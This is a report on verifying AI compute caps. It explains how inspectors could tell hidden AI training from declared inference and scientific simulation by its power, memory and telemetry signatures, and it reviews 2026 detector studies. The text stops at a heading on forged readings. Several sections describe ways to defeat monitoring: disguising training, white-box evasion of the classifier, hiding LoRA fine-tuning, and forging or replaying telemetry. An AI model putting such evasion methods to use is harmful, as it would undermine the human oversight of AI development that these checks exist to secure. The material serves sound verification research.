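# Telling hidden AI training apart from declared commercial and scientific computing

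## What are inspectors asked to tell apart?

Several proposals for governing artificial intelligence would cap the computing that anyone may use to train a new AI model, without restricting other uses of the same computers. Enforcing such a cap would require outside inspectors to visit a data centre whose owner has declared its use, such as answering users' questions with a finished model or forecasting the weather, and judge whether its computers are also secretly training a model. This task covers only sites that the inspectors already know about. Finding secret data centres or smuggled chips requires different methods.

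The machines at issue run on accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), built to do a very large number of simple calculations in parallel. Engineers measure a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second, while the size of a computing job is its total number of FLOP, however long the job took.

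Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training is the computation that sets or changes those weights. The machines feed the model a batch of examples, calculate how each weight contributed to its errors, adjust the weights a little, and repeat with the next batch. A training run is one such computation from start to finish. Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers, without changing the weights. Simulation is scientific computing that calculates, step by step, how a physical system changes over time, such as the atmosphere over the next ten days or the inside of a nuclear warhead over a few millionths of a second.

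A single cluster (a set of accelerators wired together) can do all of this, because each job comes down to the same additions and multiplications on large arrays of numbers. The operator changes the cluster's use by loading different software. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, drew on a common pool of nine Nvidia GPU models to train language models, serve them, run n-body simulations (which track many objects pulling on one another), render video and mine cryptocurrency. An inspector who counts chips therefore learns what a site is capable of, but very little about its current use. The jobs do leave different physical traces, such as differences in power draw, and the rest of this report depends on how distinct those traces are.

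### The rule that creates the problem

The most detailed version of such a rule is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and anything smaller needs neither. Existing models may stay in use, but nobody may train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they chose to limit FLOP because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The ban would cover training runs of a size that developers already carry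 out. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train.

The draft covers far more than AI companies. It measures clusters in "H100-equivalents", based on an Nvidia accelerator with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and requires every cluster larger than 16 of them to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Because there is no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips, the draft covers any hardware that could be configured for AI, and its examples of covered clusters include "every supercomputer". National weather centres and nuclear weapons laboratories therefore fall under the same monitoring as chatbot companies, although the draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites.

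Under the draft treaty, if inspectors cannot get sufficient assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the chips must be turned off and stay off. With poor detectors, the treaty would either miss the training it exists to stop or shut down much of the computing it promises to allow. The draft is still a proposal, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a range of proposals that, like this one, set a threshold of training compute and regulate the AI that exceeds it.

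A higher figure, 10^26 FLOP, also recurs in this literature. It comes from US Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s, but did not ban either. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but the 10^26 figure is still useful for working out what a very large run involves.

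### Who might be hiding the training

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish between two parties that have a reason to disguise training, and this distinction matters more than almost any detail of the detectors.

A cloud customer rents accelerators from a company that owns them. The customer chooses its own programs but does not control the hardware, the host operating system, or the software that divides machines among customers. It can try to make training look like something else, or split a run among several providers so that no single one sees much, but it cannot easily corrupt a provider's own records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that providers already log which chips a customer rented and for how many hours, for billing, and that a customer would find those entries very hard or impossible to alter. Providers also track power use and network traffic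 to keep their equipment working properly. An inspector checking on a cloud customer can therefore use the provider as a reasonably independent source of evidence.

There is no such witness when the operator itself is hiding the training, because the operator runs the monitored machines and controls the whole software stack, the job scheduling and the building. This case is common, since some leading AI firms run their own data centres. It also matters most for a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the party trying to defeat verification is a well-resourced state.

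Accelerators report their own power draw, temperature and memory use, readings known as telemetry, but those reports pass through software that the operator runs. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, observe that an operator could report made-up figures, or replay a recording from a permitted job while a hidden one runs. They argue that improving the detector would not help against an operator able and willing to do that, because the data it receives would be false.

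That leaves two broad remedies. Hardware on or beside the chip could sign the readings and protect them from tampering, which Rahman and Tajdari assume when they apply their results to operators. Or inspectors could measure from outside with their own instruments, for example by clamping a meter on an incoming power cable. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, take the second approach because it doesn't require trusting the operator's equipment or staff. The first remedy needs new secure hardware and the second needs physical access to the operator's site, neither of which the cloud case requires. Rahman and Tajdari think that tricks devised for one kind of evader carry over fairly well to the other, since training uses a certain amount of energy whoever runs it. This seems right for the disguises themselves, but it doesn't address the problem of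 forged readings.

### How big is the thing they are looking for?

Inspectors can narrow the search considerably by calculating how long a training run would take. That time is the run's total FLOP divided by the number of chips and by the useful FLOP per second each chip delivers. The useful rate is below a chip's peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, one chip does about 3.5×10^19 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore needs about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips.

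The same arithmetic gives the following times for the thresholds in the draft treaty and the old executive order, assuming the chips work together equally well at every scale.

| Size of run | Chip-days | On 16 chips | On 1,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring starts in the draft treaty) | 290 | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^24 FLOP (ban starts in the draft treaty) | 29,000 | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
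| 10^26 FLOP (former US reporting line) | 2.9 million | about 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues get shorter times for 16 chips, about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24, because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but faster, and chips running at 50% of their peak speed. Either way, inspectors are looking for a large, long computation, such as one that ties up a thousand chips for a month or a hundred thousand for about seven hours. They don't need to catch a student adjusting a small model over a weekend.

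This helps inspectors in two ways. They can rule out a small site without knowing what its chips were doing if those chips, running at full capacity, could not have reached the threshold in the period under review. The exception is when several sites pool their work. At bigger sites, inspectors can aim for a weaker claim than "no training happened here". Scher and Thiergart describe the approach as a kind of bookkeeping. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, the inspectors check as many entries as they can, and the operator then has to show that the chip-hours still unexplained are too few for a forbidden run.

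The table also shows that how long a run must last depends on the threshold and the site, so a run at a low threshold is hard to spot at a huge site. At a data centre with 100,000 chips, a developer could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP by using 1% of the chips for a month or all of them for seven hours. A run at the former US threshold would have been much easier to spot, since it would have taken the whole site four weeks. Thresholds may well have to fall over time, too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, which is why their draft also restricts research on algorithms.

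### How to score a detector

Three easily confused figures describe how well a detector separates training from other work. Suppose inspectors apply a detector to 1,000 jobs, of which 20 are training runs and 980 are permitted work. The detector flags 18 of the training runs and 49 of the permitted jobs.

- The detection rate is the share of training runs that the detector flags: 18 out of 20, or 90%. Machine-learning papers often call it recall.
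- The false-alarm rate is the share of permitted jobs that it wrongly flags: 49 out of 980, or 5%.
- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. The detector was right about 18 training runs and 931 permitted jobs, so its accuracy is 949 out of 1,000, or 94.9%.

Accuracy is the figure an inspector should trust least, because a detector that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate on these jobs while missing every training run. Improving one of the other two rates tends to worsen the other, because most detectors produce a score and somebody has to choose the level at which it counts as an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator looking for covert training would set that level low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would set it high to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

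It also matters whether a rate is measured per observation or per run. Kimpson and colleagues give some results per five-minute observation and others per run watched for a day. A day has 288 five-minute observations, so a meter with a 1% false-alarm rate per observation would raise about three false alarms a day at a site with no hidden training.

### From open question to experiments

In 2024 informed people appeared to disagree about whether this sorting was possible. Heim and colleagues were fairly optimistic. After interviewing six commercial providers, they judged that data that providers already collect could likely reveal a large job's type, such as training or inference, and how much computing it used. They knew of classifiers that were about 95% accurate on research datasets, but they doubted that these would do as well in real data centres, where hardware and software vary far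 more. They added that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator, and that a customer actively disguising the work would make the job harder.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists as an open question whether anyone can reliably classify computing jobs as training, inference or unrelated to AI. It lists two separate obstacles, which are protecting customers' privacy and coping with customers who try to game the classifier. Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying chip activity from outside measurements such as power consumption would likely be difficult against a state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the operator's code and could collect correctly labelled examples.

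Much of this disagreement arises because the groups had different parties in mind. Heim and colleagues were writing mainly about cloud customers and an honest provider, Scher and Thiergart about governments that own the machines. In 2024 nobody had much evidence on deliberate disguise, because earlier experiments had mostly sorted jobs whose owners were not trying to hide anything. Most tests of a detector against an evader came in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own telemetry, Gargiulo and Kulp used a current probe on the power supply of a single GPU, and Kimpson and colleagues used a simulated power meter for a whole data centre.

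## How do training, inference and simulation differ inside the machine?

All of these detectors rely on differences in how training, inference and simulation use the hardware. An accelerator consists mainly of arithmetic units, a bank of fast memory beside them, and network links to other accelerators. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia chips and divide AI operations into compute-bound, memory-bound and communication-bound, according to whether arithmetic, memory or the network limits their speed. Compute-bound operations run faster if the chip has more power, while the other two barely speed up within the range of power limits that Meta considered. A job's power draw over time therefore depends largely on the order and duration of these operations.

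### One step of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train a large model by putting a copy on each of many groups of chips and giving each group a different share of each batch of training text.

The first stage is the forward pass, in which each chip runs its examples through the model layer by layer and compares the predictions with the correct answers. Almost all of this is matrix multiplication (multiplying large grids of numbers), which takes about two FLOP per weight for each token, one to multiply and one to add. The arithmetic units are busy, so the chip draws a lot of power, and its memory fills with intermediate results that it will soon reuse.

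The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the gradient, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the error. Each layer needs two matrix multiplications of the same size as before, one to get the gradient for its own weights and another to carry the error back to the previous layer. That makes four FLOP per weight per token, twice the forward pass, and power stays high. Rahman and Tajdari note that training on a given number of tokens therefore takes about three times as much energy as running the model on them. But an inspector who sees only power readings doesn't know how many tokens the chips processed, and inference on three times as many tokens would use roughly the same energy.

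Next, the chips exchange gradients. Each group computed its gradient from only its own examples, so the groups must average them to change every copy of the model in the same way. Network traffic surges during the exchange, while the arithmetic units are mostly idle and power draw falls.

A training step ends with the weight update, in which each chip reads its weights, gradients and usually some running averages from earlier steps, does a few simple calculations, and writes the results back. Memory speed limits the update because the chip does so little arithmetic for each number it reads. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update helped most in recognising training from a chip's supply current, where it appears as a brief dip that inference lacks.

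No chip can start the next step until the gradient exchange is complete, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together in a regular cycle called the iteration rhythm. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from large training jobs at Microsoft. A chip there drew close to its rated maximum while computing and could fall close to its idle level while communicating. Depending on the size of the job, the swings occurred from more than once a second to once every few tens of seconds. In the job the paper analysed, they were strongest between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second. The swings at a single site can reach tens of megawatts.

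The rhythm can be measured even outside the building. The US utility Dominion found a cycle of about 2.5 seconds (0.40 Hz) in a year of measurements on its grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that engineers first took it for a stability problem and later traced it to the data centres' workloads.

Estimates of how far the power drops vary widely. Kimpson and colleagues use a drop of about 30%, following the model in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), whereas *EasyRider* (2026) says that large clusters may shed 80–95% of their load in a fraction of a second. The estimates probably differ partly because some developers overlap more communication with computing than others do. The gradients for the model's last layers are ready first, so the chips can send them while still working on the earlier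 layers. The number of chips matters too. When Kimpson and colleagues trained on a single A100, which had no other chips to wait for, its power rose and fell by only about 0.4%.

Operators can also remove the rhythm for ordinary reasons, since large power swings can damage equipment and upset the grid. Meta tried software that runs meaningless arithmetic on chips when they would otherwise be idle. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses of a very large cluster while slowing the job by less than 3%. A flat power reading therefore doesn't prove that no training is happening, even at an honest site.

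Training produces a slower power pattern in addition to the iteration rhythm. Training jobs regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model from which they can restart after a failure. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power falling steeply during these saves and rising sharply again tens of seconds later.

### Inference

Inference begins with prompt processing, in which the model takes in all the tokens of a user's request at once. This is the same computation as the forward pass in training, and the chip's arithmetic speed limits it in the same way. Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal (2026), in *From Servers to Sites*, put the power draw of prompt processing at 80–90% of a chip's rated maximum.

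During token generation, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip must read from memory both the weights and the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that with long texts this cache can be as large as the weights or larger. The arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for memory, and Wilkins and colleagues put power at 40–60% of the maximum.

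These power levels vary too much to serve as a test. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (Ma, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) measured small models on an H200 chip rated at 700 watts. Token generation drew only 147–292 watts when the chip served one user or gave short answers, but approached 700 watts when it wrote long answers for many users at once. The low figures probably understate what a commercial service would draw, because the test software left the chip idle between operations. On small laptop and edge chips, *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) found about the same average power in both phases, because moving data in and out of memory also takes a lot of energy.

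The timing of inference is a better clue. Token generation also proceeds in steps, but users send requests at irregular times and want answers of different lengths. Most services use continuous batching, in which a new request replaces a finished one without waiting for the rest of the batch, so each step handles a different mix of work. When Wilkins and colleagues measured an H100 serving a model, its power draw jumped as requests arrived, stayed up while the model wrote the answers, and fell as they finished. Separate copies of a model also exchange no gradients, so nothing synchronizes them.

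Inference for a chatbot with ordinary traffic probably does not create electrical patterns like those of training, but other kinds of inference may. The Uptime Institute's claim that inference does not create such patterns is therefore too broad as a general rule. *HyPAIC* (2026) reports that data centres commonly put prompt processing and token generation on separate machines, so some chips do only prompt processing, the phase that resembles training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that a group of such machines under steady load may show a training-like cycle, as may a large batch of inference with no users waiting, such as a bulk evaluation of a model.

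### One time step of a simulation

A weather or climate model divides the air and ocean into cells, each with its own properties, such as temperature and wind or current. At each time step, it calculates each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, simulated the whole planet this way on up to 20,480 Nvidia superchips, each of which combines a GPU with an ordinary processor. Their atmospheric model had 336 million columns of air with 90 levels each, and used 10-second time steps.

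Each chip computes one patch of the planet and needs values from neighbouring patches to update the cells along its edge, so the chips exchange boundary values at every step. Most of this traffic is small, frequent messages between neighbours, whereas gradient exchange in training involves all the copies of a model at once. In the ocean model *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), for instance, the sea-ice calculation alone takes 120 smaller steps within each time step and exchanges boundary values in every one. Communication and duplicated work along the edges took about a third of each step on four GPUs. Some calculations involve the whole grid, however, so the contrast with training isn't complete. One part of Klocke and colleagues' ocean model spends most of its time on communication among all of its processes.

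Simulations traditionally use 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors can build up over many steps, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A 64-bit job is therefore unlikely to be efficient training, but a lower-precision job could still be a simulation, since some simulations now use lower precision. Simulations also do little arithmetic for each number they read. Klocke and colleagues' atmosphere model was mostly memory-bound, and its GPUs did not need their full power budget.

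Simulations also run in repeating cycles, called time steps, and some last about as long as a training step. The strongest cycles Choukse and colleagues found in training lasted between about 0.3 and 5 seconds. On 8,192 superchips, Klocke and colleagues simulated 91.8 days per day of computing, so each 10-second time step took about 0.11 seconds. With 2,048 superchips it took about 0.3 seconds. The atmosphere and ocean also exchanged data every ten simulated minutes, which works out to every 6.5 seconds on the 8,192 superchips and 4.1 seconds in the largest run. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) reports 2.7 seconds per time step on four GPU machines.

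Similar timing doesn't guarantee a similar power signal. Klocke and colleagues set up their model so that the GPUs would rarely have to wait for the ocean calculations. A materials simulation in *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025) left its GPU idle about 600,000 times, but the pauses averaged only 15 microseconds, far too short for an ordinary power meter to detect. Large power changes at a scientific site may be unrelated to the timing of any one job. In March 2023, the compute nodes of the US supercomputer Frontier went from about 2 megawatts to over 20 as its mix of jobs changed, according to *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025).

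Simulations also write their results to disk at regular intervals. In Klocke and colleagues' model, separate processes can do this while the calculation continues, without slowing it much. Restart files, which play the same role as training checkpoints, are more disruptive because they contain the complete state of the model. The ocean's restart file was about 7,000 gibibytes and took about 35 seconds to write at the measured speed. If the chips stop computing during such a save, power could dip for about as long as it does at a training checkpoint.

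### Why one number cannot separate them

Perhaps an inspector could avoid the question of timing by measuring how much arithmetic a job does for each byte it moves to or from memory. This ratio is the job's arithmetic intensity. In the roofline model, a standard way of estimating computing speed, a chip's speed on a job can't exceed the lower of two limits:

speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory speed)

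The H200 that Ma and colleagues used can perform at most 989 trillion FLOP per second and move 4.8 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, a ratio of 206 FLOP per byte. Memory bandwidth limits workloads that perform fewer FLOP per byte than this, and arithmetic speed limits those that perform more.

A single layer might have 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 17 million, each stored as a 16-bit (two-byte) number. The chip can process one token at a time or 4,096 together.

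| Tokens processed together | Arithmetic | Data moved | Arithmetic intensity | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 million FLOP | 34 million bytes | 1 FLOP per byte | 0.03 microseconds | 7 microseconds |
| 4,096 | 137 billion FLOP | 101 million bytes | about 1,400 FLOP per byte | 139 microseconds | 21 microseconds |

The first row is token generation for one user, where the chip reads the entire layer to do very little arithmetic. The second row could be a user's long prompt or the forward pass of training, because the calculation is identical. The backward pass does twice as much of the same kind of multiplication, so it has a similar intensity.

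The categories are even less distinct in practice. *SPAD* (2025) finds that token generation moves towards the compute-bound side when a chip serves many users at once, while very short or very long prompts move prompt processing towards the memory-bound side. Training mixes compute-bound work with a memory-bound weight update. Measurements are also ambiguous. Ma and colleagues' profiling tool showed about 8 FLOP per byte for single-user token generation, instead of 1, because the chip pads small calculations with extra arithmetic and the tool counts that too.

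Rahman and Tajdari tested how much this overlap matters by running 286 non-training configurations on an H100 NVL. Of these, 115 were prompt processing, 30 were token generation, 114 were image models of two kinds, 18 used different number formats, and 9 ran only the forward part of a training job. In total, 101 of the 286 (35.3%) had an arithmetic intensity within the range they had measured for training. Prompt processing with 32-bit numbers matched training almost exactly, and one family of image models entered the range as the batches got larger, while token generation stayed memory-bound.

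Rahman and Tajdari deliberately looked for awkward cases, so the 35.3% is not a false-alarm rate for a real data centre. The sweep also included no simulations. The result still rules out a simple cut-off on arithmetic intensity, and average power has much the same problem. No single static number separates training, inference and simulation, so Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier and Kimpson and colleagues' facility-meter detector rely on how readings change over time.

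| | Training | Inference | Simulation | Where they overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power pattern | High, with a drop at each step and longer dips at checkpoints | Follows the number of active requests, usually with no common rhythm | Often below the chip's maximum, with repeating time steps | Prompt-only machines, batch inference and some simulations may have training-like cycles; smoothing can flatten training |
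| Memory | Holds weights, gradients, running averages and intermediate results; mostly compute-bound, except the update | Holds weights and a cache that changes with requests; token generation is usually memory-bound | Holds the state of the grid; often memory-bound | Prompt processing has the same arithmetic intensity as a forward pass |
| Network traffic | Large exchanges among all copies of the model at every step | Mostly among the chips serving one copy | Small, frequent exchanges between neighbours | Some simulations also communicate across the whole machine |
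| Number format | Mostly 16-bit or 8-bit | Mostly 16-bit or lower | Traditionally 64-bit | Training and inference share formats; some simulations use lower precision |

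## Can a chip's own readings reveal training?

A chip's own readings can reveal training quite reliably on small Nvidia machines, as long as the readings are genuine. The main evidence is a June 2026 study by Rahman and Tajdari, who built a detector that uses these readings, spent five rounds trying to defeat it, and measured how often disguised training went undetected. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty that such a detector would help enforce.

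The detector uses nine readings that Nvidia GPUs have been able to report for about a decade: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the clock speeds of the arithmetic units and of the memory, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip over its link to the rest of the computer. Collecting them once a second doesn't measurably slow the job. The readings don't include the model's weights or training data, so a company might accept this monitoring more readily than an inspection of its code.

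### Earlier detectors

Security researchers had already used a similar method to detect covert cryptocurrency mining, in which criminals use other people's computers to earn digital currency. In *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019) recorded 28 kinds of processor event, such as failed memory look-ups, ten times a second on two laptops. They ran 11 mining programs and 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls, a game and a molecular simulation. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, distinguished mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other.

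That study also found that a profile built on one type of processor was useless on another. It found, too, that a miner could probably avoid detection only by mining more slowly or running extra calculations alongside, either of which would reduce the profit. Gangwal and colleagues assumed that no miner would accept the loss. That assumption is weaker for a government training a model in secret, which may be willing to pay for a slower run.

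Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, applied the idea to GPUs in a working computing centre. They labelled 3,430 jobs and used seven GPU readings, including power, temperature and memory use, taken about nine times a second. Their best method, again a random forest, was 93.0% accurate at identifying which of 26 neural networks was running, based on one minute of readings from the middle of a job. The best accuracy using the first minute was 83.2%, possibly because different jobs load and prepare data in similar ways.

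Every labelled job in this experiment was a neural network, so it didn't test whether AI can be told apart from other computing, although Rahman and Tajdari cite it as evidence that it can. The experiment does suggest that telemetry is less private than it first appears, since seven readings could reveal which of 26 networks a customer is running without containing any of the customer's data.

### How the 2026 detector works

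Rahman and Tajdari's software cuts each recording into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculates 166 numbers for each. These include the average and spread of each reading, how closely power draw resembles its level a few seconds earlier, how fast memory use grows, and how much of the time the chip is idle. A random forest of 400 trees then estimates the probability that the window shows training. Logistic regression, which can only add up weighted numbers, was 89.8% accurate on the same task, about eight percentage points worse than the forest, which shows that combinations of the numbers matter.

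The version they propose for actual use makes the decision in two stages:

1. A first forest decides whether the job is AI at all. It uses all the numbers, because AI jobs tend to stand out by their memory use, power draw and heavy use of the arithmetic units.
2. If the job is AI, a second forest decides whether it is training or inference. It ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed and uses only patterns over time. Absolute levels depend on the particular chip and model, and an evader can imitate them fairly easily.

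Sampling once per second can track only cycles of two seconds or longer, and many training jobs iterate faster than that. These shorter cycles either average out or show up as a distorted, slower pattern. The detector must therefore get much of its information from other signals, such as how a job fills memory and how steadily it draws power.

### Results without a new disguise

The experiments covered 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 data-centre accelerator. (The paper's counts by category add up to only 149 or 152 workloads, but its run counts are consistent.) There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work. Of the training runs, 421 were disguised, and the rest trained models ranging from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion weights.

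Across all nine GPU models, the detector classified 98.2% of 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and had a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. Rahman and Tajdari kept all the windows from a run together, so the detector was never tested on a run it had learned from. Shorter windows worked nearly as well, with 98.15% accuracy at five seconds.

The test behind the 98.2% figure must have included disguised training, because it covered 1,396 runs and only 983 of the 1,404 were undisguised. The detector had, however, learned from other runs that used the same disguises. Even so, later work cites the result as one for honest operators. Gargiulo and Kulp, for example, describe it as reliable detection when the operator is "non-adversarial", a label the original paper also uses in one place.

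On undisguised jobs alone, Rahman and Tajdari report 100% accuracy for GPU models the detector was trained on. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on it, accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine models and at least 99.4% for the other. This is much better than the cryptomining detector's accuracy on an unfamiliar processor, probably because the AI detector was trained on eight kinds of chip instead of one. Detectors trained only on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. Accuracy was somewhat lower on unfamiliar software than on unfamiliar hardware, averaging 97.6% on ordinary workloads the detector hadn't seen.

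A 3.06% false-alarm rate is odd for a detector that makes no mistakes on undisguised jobs, since all the permitted work was undisguised. The most likely explanation is that the perfect score came from a detector trained without disguised examples. Training the detector to recognise disguised jobs probably also made it flag more permitted work.

The 3.06% is also a rate per 30-second window, so a chip doing only permitted work would set off about 88 false alarms a day, and a thousand such chips about 88,000. Inspectors would have to look for chips that the detector flags repeatedly. That would work well if the errors were scattered at random, because few permitted jobs would set off many alarms. If the errors came mostly from a few kinds of permitted job, those jobs could look like training for as long as they ran, and watching them longer wouldn't help.

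### Five rounds of disguise

Rahman and Tajdari then worked in rounds, each time designing new ways to disguise training, trying them on the existing detector, and retraining it with the new examples. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. In every round, once a detector had learned from examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise 100% of the time.

The more important test uses disguises that the inspectors have never seen. For each family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari trained a detector on ordinary jobs and the other families, then tested it on the family they had left out. The table compares these results with how the previous round's detector performed when the new disguises first appeared. Round 1 used a detector trained without any disguises. Each range runs from the hardest disguise to catch to the easiest.

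| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous detector | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Hiding the signs of training across GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
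| 5 | Designed with access to the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The average detection rate for an unseen family was 95.2% over the first four rounds and 92.2% over all five. These averages weight every family equally, so they hide some low rates. The detector caught fewer than 90% in five of the 20 families, and only 59.1% in the worst family from the first four rounds, a family that kept the chip's utilisation low. A real evader would choose whichever disguise worked best, so the lowest rates matter more to an inspector than the average.

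The detection rates on unseen disguises also don't account for false alarms. Every run in a left-out family was training, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The 3.06% false-alarm rate comes from the pooled test, in which the detector had been trained on all the disguises, and may not hold for the detectors in the table.

Round 5 was a white-box test, in which the evader could examine the detector's inner workings. The new disguises escaped the round 4 detector up to 94% of the time. After retraining on other white-box disguises, the detector caught an average of 87.4% of hidden full fine-tuning jobs, which adjust all the weights of an existing model. It caught only 42.6% of hidden LoRA jobs, which leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. Developers mostly use LoRA to adapt finished models, so this weakness matters more for the draft treaty's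 limit on further training of existing models than for its ban on large new ones.

Rahman and Tajdari call the white-box case a disaster scenario, comparable to an AI developer stealing the regulator's detector. But they released their own classifier and invited others to attack it. An inspectorate that used the published version would give every evader white-box access, so it would need a private version. That could be awkward under a treaty if each side wants to check how the other's detector classifies workloads.

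Disguised training was much easier to detect when it ran on several GPUs, which is closer to what a treaty needs to catch. The four families of disguise that used up to eight data-centre GPUs had average detection rates of at least 99.6%, even when they were left out of the detector's training data. Rahman and Tajdari think this is because chips that train together have to exchange data, which leaves a pattern on each chip. The nine readings don't directly measure traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in these machines, so if this explanation is right, the detector must be picking up the exchanges indirectly, through changes in power and activity.

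### Gaps in the tests

The largest machine tested had eight GPUs, while the smallest run that the draft treaty bans would occupy a thousand chips for about a month. Training at that scale also depends on networks between machines, which none of the experiments included. Rahman and Tajdari expect such training to remain distinctive because it involves so much communication. This seems plausible, but nobody has yet shown it with this detector.

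The permitted work was also narrower than what inspectors would find at real sites. For commercial data centres, the most serious omission is inference for many users at once, because most of them would declare it. For scientific sites, the evidence is 65 runs, less than 5% of the total, of tasks such as n-body simulations and Fourier transforms, which break a signal into its component frequencies. The n-body and Fourier programs are also much simpler than a full weather model. The 3.06% figure is therefore weak evidence about how often the detector would wrongly flag a weather centre's work as training.

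All the chips were Nvidia models released since 2020, although AMD, Huawei, Google and Amazon also make AI accelerators. The disguises used PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building AI models, rather than custom low-level code, which would give an evader finer control over the chip. Because the same two researchers designed both the disguises and the detector, an "unseen" disguise was often similar to ones the detector had been trained on.

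The short runs probably made the detector's task harder than an inspector's would be. They lasted less than three minutes on average, while a large training run lasts days or weeks. An inspector would have far more data, and the evader would have to keep up the disguise for the whole run.

### Richer readings

Chips can report much more detail than these nine readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses counters that record what a GPU does during each small program it runs. According to Rahman and Tajdari, *Wave* identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy from 24 counters, but collecting them adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. The slowdown comes from Nsight Compute, an Nvidia debugging tool that was never meant for continuous use.

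The code release for *Wave*, from sept-usc, describes tests of whether a model running inference is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. This is a different question, so *Wave*'s accuracy isn't comparable with the 98.2%. The tests would help check a declared inference job, but they don't include training. Given the slowdown, an inspector might run such a check on a small sample of jobs and use the nine basic readings the rest of the time.

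Detailed monitoring may not always be so slow. *ShadowScope* (2025) proposes building checks into the GPU itself and estimates an average slowdown of 4.6%. The method is meant to detect tampering with GPU programs and would require a change to the chip's design, but the estimate suggests that much of *Wave*'s slowdown comes from using a debugging tool and could be avoided in future hardware.

### Forged readings

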